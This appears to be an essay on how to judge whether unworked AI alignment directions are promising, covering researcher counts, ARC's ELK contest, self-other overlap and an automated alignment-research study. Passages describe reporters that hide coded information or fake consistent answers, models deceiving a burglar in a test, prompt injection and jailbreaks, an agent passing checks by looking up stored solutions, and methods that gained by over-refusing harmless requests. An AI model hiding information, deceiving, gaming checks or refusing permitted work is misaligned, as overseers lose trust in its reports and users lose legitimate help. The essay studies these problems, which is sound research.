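Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through this release. An expert had chosen these problems for their difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved in about three months.

Some open Erdős problems may have been easier than their reputations suggested. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

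Erdős and two colleagues also guessed wrong about problem 74, which concerns infinite networks. Astra solved it in all six attempts, once for $47, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call elementary. Mathematicians also generally believed Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, until an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

If everyone who works on a conjecture believes it, they will mostly try to prove it, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard it would be to disprove. Their attempts are not independent, much as researchers' judgments are not independent when they have all heard the same colleague's opinion. But this can't be the main explanation for the recent successes, because only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples.

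A simpler explanation is that the searchers changed. Decades of failure by good mathematicians are strong evidence that a problem is hard for people with their knowledge and methods, but much weaker evidence that it is hard for a system that can draw on most branches of mathematics at once. The disproof of the 1946 conjecture used algebraic number theory, a distant branch that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Earlier failures become weaker evidence when a new tool arrives, as they did for neural networks once researchers had graphics cards.

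Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worries that good open problems are being mined like a non-renewable resource. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now attract a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they stop, an apparent lack of researchers will be weaker evidence against a direction than it is now, because some people will be working on it without saying so.

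### Problems with a statement and an answer

Judging the answers was difficult, even though a proof either settles an Erdős problem or doesn't. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, one thought a step lacked rigour, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Lean can settle disputes like that one, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask or whether somebody has already answered it.

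Unlike an Erdős problem, an alignment research direction seldom has a statement to prove or disprove. Interpretability has none, and researchers who work on it disagree about what would count as success. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. They cite Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Most of the work on a new alignment direction is finding the right statement.

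The share of easy finds in alignment could be higher or lower than 2%. Mathematicians can recognise a correct solution, which should help them clear away easy problems, yet they left some unsolved for decades. A field with slower and vaguer feedback, such as alignment, may leave more, but its easy finds would also be harder to recognise. If an automated system for alignment research tried 700 neglected directions in a week, no proof checker could reduce the results to a short list, and researchers might still disagree years later about which had worked.

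## The size and youth of alignment research

Examining most alignment directions has required people, and until recently very few were doing it. By comparison, an AI system can attempt 700 mathematics problems in a week. Yudkowsky asked whether he should have concluded from the lack of academic work on alignment before 2015 that there was nothing productive to do. That conclusion would have been justified only if enough competent people had looked at the problem and had some reason to take it up.

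### Alignment before 2015

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety, lists only three other technical groups or individuals that started before 2015: DeepMind, the Czech company GoodAI, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The sizes he gives for the five add up to 56 people, but most of the five were smaller then. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought the whole field had only about 30 people as late as 2017.

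In *Inadequate Equilibria*, an imaginary cynical economist hears about the Bank of Japan's supposed blunder and asks who is passing up a reward. Hardly anybody was passing up a reward by ignoring alignment in 2014, because an academic who wanted to work on controlling superhuman AI had few places to publish, almost no grants to apply for, and no system nearly capable enough to test ideas on.

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 of them shared about $7 million. Some applicants had no doubt relabelled existing work, but the number who applied as soon as funding was available makes it hard to believe that academics had already considered the subject and found nothing in it.

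There had been productive work to do, and academics had also done some of it under other names. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described how a person could train a program by approving or disapproving of its actions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a related method for deep neural networks in 2017, and companies later used versions of it to train chatbots.

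The field may not have been able to use hundreds of people in 2014, because many of today's directions need language models. For example, one popular direction is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and no model wrote out its reasoning in 2014. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first in an annual series of surveys, reports that the active directions had "changed completely" in five years. MIRI's mathematical work on idealised agents did not become the centre of the field, and by McAleese's account its research programme ended in 2024. Someone who concluded in 2014 that alignment was a dead end would have been wrong, but there was a better case for concluding that most of it was too early.

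### Counting the researchers

McAleese estimated that technical AI safety research had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and 600 in 2025, where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Another 100 people worked on policy and other non-technical questions in 2022, and about 500 in 2025. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment, since it includes tests of what models can do and ways to contain a model that may be misaligned.

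For the 2025 figure, he used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the size of each. He found 70 technical organisations, of which 68 were still active, with 620 FTEs. An exponential curve fitted to his yearly figures rises by 21% a year.

The doubling since 2022 is only a rough estimate. His 2022 total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558, and included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students. The 2025 list has no category for such people. Without those 80, staff at the listed organisations roughly tripled, though part of the increase must come from a more thorough search. The 2025 list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

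A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Plenty of academics do relevant research without using the label, and the list omitted several Chinese groups that do use it. It also gave the researcher's own centre 10 FTEs, when he would have said 18. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, which leads to overcounting, but he expected the undercounting to be larger. McAleese agreed that his figure was only a proxy for the size of the field.

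A second estimate supports the objection. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers a year of published work and gives a rough number of full-time equivalents for most directions. The low ends of its ranges add up to about 1,640, which counts some people several times because they work on more than one direction. But about 500 of the total comes from the teams at AI companies that adjust models after initial training so they behave well, and McAleese's list has only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI.

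Arb Research also thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, McAleese's 620 FTEs in September 2025 would have grown to about 750 by October 2026.

### Nine people per direction

Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 directions, so McAleese's 620 FTEs average roughly nine per direction, but the directions vary widely in size. Of the 64 with an estimate, five have at least 100 people each and account for more than half of the 1,640, while eighteen have ten people or fewer. The median range is 10 to 50, which is higher than nine because of the double counting and the company teams.

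The boundaries between directions are partly a matter of taste. According to *Methodology*, the notes that accompany the review, an agenda may be a set of similar methods, a set of similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". If Arb Research had split the field into 140 directions, each would have four or five people.

None of this directly measures how many people have looked at a direction that nobody works on. To estimate that, you need to know how much work the field has ever done to examine directions. If the workforce has always grown at 21% a year, all the technical safety research up to 2025 comes to about 3,500 researcher-years, half of it since early 2022. The roughly 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference, ICML, in 2021 would match that total in about six weeks of full-time work.

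If researchers spend a tenth of their time examining directions other than their own, and a serious look takes a month, they would have taken about 4,200 serious looks in 3,500 researcher-years. This is probably an overestimate, since many of them are junior or are engineers who carry out other people's ideas.

If these looks land on possible directions at random, with an average of *m* each, the Poisson formula gives a probability of e^(−mg) that nobody takes up a good direction and e^(−mb) that nobody takes up a bad one, where *g* and *b* are again the take-up rates per look. Finding a direction unworked therefore multiplies the odds that it is good by

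e^(−m(g − b))

With the invented numbers from the opening example (rates of 30% and 5%, and a 10% starting chance that a direction is good), the results depend heavily on how many possible directions there are.

| Possible directions | Average serious looks at each | Chance that an unworked one is good |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 12 | 0.6% |
| 700 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 3,500 | 1.2 | 7.6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The field has explored the possible directions quite thoroughly if the 70 existing ones are a fifth of the total, but it has barely started if they are a fiftieth. The number of researchers can't settle this, although people often cite it as if it could.

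The field's youth has a more definite effect. About a third of looks took place in the last two years. In the middle row, a direction that became possible only two years ago has therefore had about two looks instead of six, and its chance of being good is 6.5% instead of 2.4%. Such directions should be common in alignment, where the systems researchers study change every few months.

Researchers' attention is also spread unevenly across problems. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), another page of the review, sorts directions by the difficulties they might help with. It finds 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility may have fewer directions because researchers have neglected it, or because they tried to work on it and found it harder to make progress.

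### Whether small, young fields have more left to find

The best evidence on field size complicates the idea that small fields have more good directions left than large ones because fewer people have searched them. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them, to find out what happens when a field publishes more papers each year.

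Chu and Evans found that as a field grows, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, the list of the most-cited papers stops changing, and a new paper becomes less likely ever to join it. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that people with too much to read fall back on well-known work, which leaves a new idea little chance to gain a following.

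As a field grows, more people can look at an unworked direction, but each is less likely to take it up because their attention is on the famous work. In a large field, somebody may well have published your idea already and had no response, while in a small one it is more likely that nobody has tried it. Either field could have many good directions left. Chu and Evans don't compare how many, because they measured citations rather than the number of good ideas that people missed.

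Alignment is small by this standard. Arb Research's survey for 2025 links to about 800 items, selected from more than 2,000. If the pattern Chu and Evans found extends to a field this size, a newcomer with a good result has a fair chance of being noticed by most of the people who matter. But much alignment research competes for attention at enormous machine learning conferences, and even the alignment literature is getting hard to follow. Arb Research included about 200 links in its 2023 review and 300 in its 2024 review, and it describes the 2025 survey as too long to read.

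The evidence on age is more encouraging. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher produces as a line of research gets older. They used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. That pace held for decades, but sustaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They found that research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields, and that across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

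One natural explanation is that people make the easy improvements first. If so, a field with only 3,500 researcher-years behind it should still have some easy ones left. This is a better argument for unworked alignment directions than the field's size, because it is based on how much work people have done rather than how many researchers there are today.

But Bloom and colleagues compared each line of research with its own past, so a young field might be more productive now than it will be later and still be very hard. They also chose subjects where they could measure progress, such as transistors per chip and bushels per acre. Alignment has no such measure, so nobody can calculate its research productivity or tell whether it is falling. The field is also less young than you would guess from its headcount, because it borrows most of its methods from machine learning, where people have been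 making the easy improvements for decades.

On the other hand, alignment may keep acquiring new easy problems as models change, which a chip designer in 1990 could not expect. Emergent misalignment, the side effect of training on insecure code, became its own research direction within a year. Arb Research lists 17 pieces of work on it and estimates that 10 to 50 people are involved.

### Other people who may have looked

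The total of 4,200 looks leaves out people in machine learning who don't work on safety, and they far outnumber those who do. If just 2% of the people who attended ICML in 2021 each took one serious look a year at an alignment direction, they would add 600 looks annually. Under the same assumptions as before, the whole safety field took about 740 in 2025.

How many machine learning researchers outside alignment consider a direction probably depends on the direction. A method that makes chatbots more reliable is worth money, so thousands of capable people have reason to consider it. If nobody is working on such a method, that is a reason to be suspicious of it. A method that would matter only for systems much more capable than today's offers no comparable incentive, and most machine learning researchers who passed it over will have done so without examining it. Outsiders also explored some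 directions, such as dictionary learning, before alignment researchers did.

Companies may have explored some directions without telling anyone. *Methodology* explains that the review relies on public information and is therefore "off by some additional unknown factor". Some directions that look empty must have people working on them. Companies may have tried others and quietly dropped them, and an outsider can't tell these apart from the ones nobody tried. A newcomer's work is less valuable if somebody else will do it anyway, and less likely to succeed if a company has already tried the direction and dropped it. But safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares, so they can have explored only a limited number of directions in secret.

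Failures also go unrecorded outside companies. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive directions, which had two entries in 2025. The field's active directions changed completely in five years, so people must have abandoned many more than two, mostly without writing down why. Arb Research also found that technical criticism of existing directions is fairly rare. A newcomer therefore shouldn't take the lack of a published objection as a sign that nobody had one.

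Many researchers' judgments of a direction may also not be independent. The review lists Open Philanthropy as a funder of 26 of its roughly 70 directions. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, also paid for the review. If its staff doubt a direction, researchers who depend on its grants have good reason to doubt it too. Training programmes can have a similar effect. In the summer of 2022, one of the main programmes, now called MATS, had about 31 fellows and six mentors. If the fellows got their ideas of what was promising from their mentors, their views were closer to six independent opinions than to 31.

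If copying of this kind cuts the number of independent looks from six to three, the chance that an unworked direction is good rises from 2.4% to 5%. But the same funder may also be the reason the direction stays empty, and a newcomer who finds a real gap may have trouble getting paid to fill it. It helps that the field has other funders, which according to the review include the British government's AI Security Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI companies.

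### "Almost nobody"

Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) claimed in *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June, that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They had just talked to someone who assumed that a large share of the safety community was doing so. They listed only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a theoretical approach by Paul Christiano; parts of Google DeepMind; some scattered individuals; and probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation. They wrote that most other people in AI safety did indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks and advising on policy.

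One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" were doing what he would call direct alignment work. He included people who study how training on one task changes a model's behaviour on others, develop ways to supervise models on work that is hard to check, or reverse-engineer networks. He accepted that the field had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods that would keep working however capable AI became, and he thought machine learning researchers underrated the more ambitious methods. But he thought excluding the incremental work stretched the definition of alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett added a note conceding that their original title had been "unnecessarily provocative" and that they weren't confident where to draw the line.

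The two sides disagree mainly about how much today's models can teach us about superintelligence. A commenter on *PSA* who only partly agreed with the narrow view explained its reasoning that what works on current systems may tell us little about far more capable ones, and that anyone trying to align current systems will be drawn to methods that depend on the model being weak. Another pointed out that engineers have usually learned by trial and error. A third objected that nobody can safely do this with a superintelligence, because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious error. A fourth asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability counted as alignment when work that builds on existing interpretability methods did not.

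Several people in the discussion had an intermediate target in mind: a method that works on the first superintelligent systems, but not necessarily on every later one. That could be enough if those first systems were aligned and had time to help align their successors. The work that a few hundred people are doing on current models looks much more relevant to this target than to the more ambitious one.

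The relevant headcount for judging an unworked direction is the number of people who would have had a reason to consider it. If the direction would improve the models of 2026, that includes the few hundred in the reply, the company teams and a good part of the machine learning field. If it makes sense only as a theory of superintelligence, the number is much smaller. Arb Research's survey has estimates for eight theoretical directions, which add up to between 14 and 73 people. If 50 people each spend a tenth of their time on reviews that each take a month of work, together they can complete about 60 reviews a year.

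These few people may also share assumptions about what an answer should look like. One commenter said that many of those working on alignment theory five years earlier had expected human-level AI to require fundamental insights into intelligence, and that the success of large language models left their work with no obvious place. Another replied that plenty of theorists had never believed this. *PSA* contains evidence for this reply, a passage the second commenter had written ten years earlier, which argued that AI might reach human level without any new ideas about how intelligence works and that alignment researchers should make this possibility their largest focus.

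## Deliberate searches for overlooked alignment directions

A headcount is only weak evidence of how many good directions a field has missed, and several groups have instead searched for them directly. Holden Karnofsky did this for philanthropy as a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He initially assumed that donors paid for good stories rather than good ideas, so anyone who analysed the options carefully should find enormous opportunities that nobody had funded. By 2013, when he wrote GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency*, he had found such opportunities much harder to identify than he expected.

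GiveWell's best guess at a promising cause that everyone had ignored was meta-research, the study of how to make research more reliable. In 2012 its staff went through the major foundations and couldn't identify one that worked on it. When they got involved, they found several major funders specifically interested in meta-research, and others that funded such projects as part of their work on a particular field. Most of the specialised funders were about as new to the subject as GiveWell, so several funders had noticed the same gap at roughly the same time.

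Causes that sounded far-fetched also had funding. Governments and others were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, and American spending on biodefence had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to more than $1 billion in the 2010 budget. Karnofsky concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignored, though many areas might have too little money. He thought people are drawn to work that looks neglected, and foundation staff had told him the same. Because one or two unusual funders can fill a gap, an unfashionable area may not be neglected, and the way to tell is to find out who is working on it.

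Brian Tomasik, commenting under the essay, wasn't surprised that every cause had somebody working on it, and said that what mattered was whether enough people did. He also thought people with unusual values should expect to find more gaps, because few others are looking for the same things. Karnofsky agreed, but added that if an opportunity looks both excellent and ignored only because of your values, that is some reason to doubt your values. The same could apply to an alignment researcher whose favourite direction looks good only on an unusual view of how AI will develop.

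### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran one of the largest searches in alignment, looking for new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting an AI to tell us what it knows even when we can't check the answer.

In ARC's standard example, an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the untouched room. The predicted video would then look fine, although the AI's internal state might contain the information that the diamond was gone. ARC planned to train a second program, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions about it.

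People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a reporter that honestly translates the AI's internal state gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human watching the video would believe. They differ only when the human would be fooled, and the training data contains no such cases. ARC called the honest reporter a direct translator and the other a human simulator, and worried that training would produce the simulator because it might be simpler.

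In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that there were many possible ways to train a reporter and that it had explored only a small fraction of them. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample it had described so far. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by mid-January, and that eight of them shared $70,000. *ELK prize results* records that by the end ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000.

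Sixteen percent of the proposals survived the known counterexamples. ARC then described a new counterexample to each of the main approaches. The table covers the 29 prizewinning entries listed by approach.

| Approach | Entries | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides information in details nobody can check |
| Penalise the reporter for using too much of the AI's internal state | 6 | Predicting a human's beliefs may need less of that state than telling the truth does |
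| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger AIs | 3 | A stronger AI may represent the world in a completely new way |
| Compress the internal state first | 2 | The best compression may itself simulate a human |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | 1 | A tiny change in the internal state may mean a large change in the world |
| Change the internal state and check that the answers stay consistent | 1 | The reporter detects the change and makes up consistent answers |

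In the most popular approach, another AI had to guess the first AI's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help it because they contain real information, but the reporter could encode the same information in its choice of words. Entrants therefore restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide a code in its answers about facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

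ARC's test is unusually strict. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can describe a plausible situation where the proposal fails. It wasn't sure that its counterexample to compression could run on a real computer, and it warned that failing to win a prize didn't consistently mean a proposal had little value. The 16% is therefore hard to compare with success rates for ideas that only had to improve a measurement.

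The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that most of the 197 proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. The proposals therefore contain far fewer than 197 independent ideas. This overlap could mean that ARC had covered the possibilities better than it thought. But the entrants all started from ARC's description of the problem and its examples of possible strategies, which may have led them to similar ideas.

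### Refine and MIRI

Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, thought alignment needed more people with their own research directions. One obstacle he describes in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* is that newcomers who start alone get almost no feedback, because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any. In 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month paid programme meant to produce researchers with "radically different agendas".

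By that standard, Shimi scores the result zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and a fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Still, the participants published about 25 posts between them, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

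Five people are too few to show that such directions are rare. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding one, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. Three months is also very little time to learn a field and then depart from it.

Shimi blamed the design of the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in alignment already used, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people ready to do independent research and taught them the state of the field earlier. He decided against a second group, partly because other training programmes had grown. But a commenter pointed out that the largest of these, MATS, matches each participant with a mentor and doesn't particularly encourage new agendas. Shimi agreed that MATS probably wouldn't reach people from very different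 backgrounds.

Experienced researchers can also search for several years and find little. MIRI began a set of new research directions in 2017 and kept most of the work private. In its 2020 end-of-year update, it said that the research its leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress, and that they were turning much of their attention to finding something more promising. Outsiders learned that a serious attempt had disappointed the people making it, but they didn't learn enough about the work to tell whether their own ideas resembled it. Someone could therefore repeat part of MIRI's research and believe that nobody had tried it.

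### Self-other overlap

*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's 2025 review, describes a programme of about 15 full-time equivalents at AE Studio, an American software company. The programme looks for overlooked ideas, builds prototypes, and lends engineers to theorists. AE Studio prefers ideas with a "negative alignment tax", meaning they would make a model both safer and more capable. The projects otherwise have little in common. One studies what language models report about their own experience, and another uses concepts from mechanics to describe how models process text.

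The best-known project is self-other overlap, which Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio described in 2024 in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. The idea comes from research on empathy, which has found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. To deceive someone, you have to track the difference between what you know and what you want them to believe. A model that represents itself and others more similarly might therefore deceive people less.

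The training starts with pairs of prompts that are nearly identical, except that one is about the model and the other is about someone else. The researchers run both through the model and record the activity of its artificial neurons at a chosen layer. If *sᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i* on the first prompt, *oᵢ* is its activity on the second, and there are *d* neurons, training minimises

(1/d) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

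which is the average squared difference between the two. Nothing in this formula mentions honesty, and the researchers don't need examples of honest answers.

They tested the result with a story about a burglar who has time to search only one room and asks the model which room contains the more valuable object. The model has been told that it wants to keep that object. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters gave the deceptive answer about 74% of the time before the training and about 17% afterwards. Two larger models deceived the burglar every time before the training and less than 10% of the time afterwards, with little loss of ability on other tasks.

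These results could also mean that training blurred the models' distinction between themselves and others. A model that confuses "which room should the burglar search?" with "which room would I search?" will name the room with the valuable object, which is the truthful answer, without having become more honest. A useful assistant also needs this distinction to understand that the user's allergy is not its own. Supporters can reply that the models kept most of their abilities, so training can't have erased the distinction altogether. Even so, a more capable model might learn to represent a deception somewhere the training doesn't reach.

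Self-other overlap looks like a real find in that few people had tried it and the first results were good. No one has yet shown that it prevents deception in situations its inventors didn't design. The tests of Transformer variants and optimizers showed that ideas often look better in their inventors' experiments than in other people's.

### Asking economists

Shimi couldn't attract people from distant fields with advertisements on alignment websites. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to reach them through the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million for research grants. The project publishes lists of open problems in terms that specialists in economics, complexity theory and several other disciplines will recognise.

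*Economic Theory and Game Theory* is UK AISI's list of problems for economists. One problem starts from Gabriel Carroll's 2015 proof that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the employer's best contract is linear, meaning that pay rises in proportion to output. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. That assumption isn't safe to make about a very capable AI, so AISI asks what arrangement is best without it, given that making an AI less dangerous may also make it less useful.

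UK AISI also asks how the possibility of retraining would affect debate, a proposed method in which AIs argue with one another to help a human find the truth. Most economic models of persuasion assume that the person sending a message has fixed goals. But an AI's developers can retrain it if they dislike what it reveals, and an AI that knows this has a reason to hide its goals.

These problems probably had few researchers because hardly anyone knew both economics and alignment well enough to see them. Until recently, the lack of economists working on them was almost no evidence about their quality. Now that there is a list of the problems and funding to work on them, a continued lack would be stronger evidence. If economists who have read the list still prefer other work after five years, the problems may be harder or less rewarding than they look.

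The grants are too recent to show what the recruits will find. The recruits may also converge on similar ideas, as ARC's entrants did. Debate appears in two of the four groups of problems on the economists' list, so some newcomers will apply their new methods to an approach that alignment researchers were already pursuing.

### Sixteen hundred methods

An automated researcher can try far more ideas than a contest or a training programme. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading.

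For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and shared their results on a forum. Each method had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a small open model. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. A separate program then tested each trained model on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect score, as a fraction of that gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others.

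The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues were looking for the best method for each problem rather than an overall success rate, but some of their other measurements suggest how many methods helped. For two of the problems, they took methods from different points on the leaderboard and had another AI invent situations to provoke the bad behaviour, then rate it from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

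| Method's position among those with a positive score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods did about as well as the winners. The table includes only four methods per problem and leaves out those that scored zero or clearly damaged the model's other abilities. In two larger experiments, agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. In the first, 116 of 340 trained models improved on all ten, and in the second, 141 of 227 did. But some of these models had improved by refusing harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues rejected those that refused such requests measurably more often than the untrained model.

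These rates are higher than most of the success rates for new ideas in the earlier table. However, the agents could copy and adjust whatever had already worked, so their methods were not independent ideas, and any improvement counted as a success. The rates therefore measure how often small changes to a promising method help, not how often a new direction works.

The agents also explored less widely than one might expect from the number 1,601. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a well-known earlier paper. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, the methods were only as varied as if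 the agents had used about 1.3 of eight families of method equally.

Chen and colleagues then pushed the agents to be original by allowing only methods that another AI rated as surprising. On the original tests, the surprising methods did better than the usual ones for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. In the invented situations, the surprising method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. So in one of the two cases, the agents had overlooked a better approach until they were made to look for it.

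### Where the warning gets stronger

Each agent in the automated search cost about $4 an hour, so the trials cost roughly $6 per method, plus the computing needed for training. At that price, people could soon test most simple ideas for reducing a measurable kind of bad behaviour. If good methods usually pass such a test, a recorded failure is strong evidence against an idea. The agents also record each method before testing it and post the result afterwards, which human researchers seldom do, so a newcomer with access to the records could see which ideas had failed.

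Even a large search, though, is little evidence against an idea the agents never tried. For example, a thousand trials of one family of methods are weak evidence against the other seven. Half an hour of training on a small model may also be too little to test an idea that needs scale, as neural networks did in the 1990s.

Much of alignment has no test of this kind. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's contest, as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. We might then be confident that a misaligned model was aligned. An automated search that reported no good ideas would be just as hard to check.

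This problem can arise even in a field with many automatic checks. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for eight projects on chip-design software. They classified almost 98% of 2,380 recent papers in that field as work that a computer could carry out and check. Yet in one project, an agent's program passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored solutions, and failed only when somebody gave it a circuit that wasn't in the store. The checks had confirmed that the circuits worked, but not that the program could design new ones.

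Zhu and colleagues expect agents to make progress sooner on neglected details than on goals that many people have already optimised. Their agents found that 9 of the 40 operations in an established program were redundant, but missed their target of a 5% improvement in a heavily studied part of chip design. If alignment is similar, the easiest gains from trials that need few resources will come from overlooked problems that have a good test.

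Easy trials could therefore make the absence of researchers stronger evidence against a direction in one part of alignment and weaker evidence in another. If researchers move to problems that agents can help them with, the remaining problems will get fewer serious looks. In the earlier example with 700 possible directions, halving the number of looks roughly doubled the chance that a direction nobody was working on was good.

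Building a test for a neglected problem could move it into the first group, but one test may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise a single test of prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two tests the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

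## Private information and comparative advantage in early interpretability research

Everyone who entered ARC's contest started from the same published description of the problem. Someone who has worked on a subject for years may have evidence that the people who passed over a direction lacked, such as an unpublished experiment or a result from another discipline. This private information can give one person good grounds to enter a direction that others have left.

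The direction in the opening example starts with a 10% chance of being good and looks less likely to be good each time a researcher decides not to pursue it. Suppose you now run an experiment and get a result that is 20 times as likely if the direction is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds that the direction is good by 20.

| Others who looked and passed | Without your evidence | With your evidence |
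|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 69% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 62% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Your result makes the direction a better than even bet if only one person has passed on it, but the direction is still a long shot if ten people have passed independently. To reach even odds after ten passes, you would need a result about 190 times likelier if the direction is good than if it is bad. You also can't multiply the odds this way if the ten had seen the same result, because they may have known a good reason to discount it.

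A likelihood ratio of 20 is hard to achieve. If bad directions pass your test one time in ten, even good directions that always pass are only ten times more likely to pass than bad ones.

### What a few people at OpenAI had seen

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its neurons and the weights that connect them. Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights in 2018. By March 2020, he and a few colleagues at OpenAI had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes what they found, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

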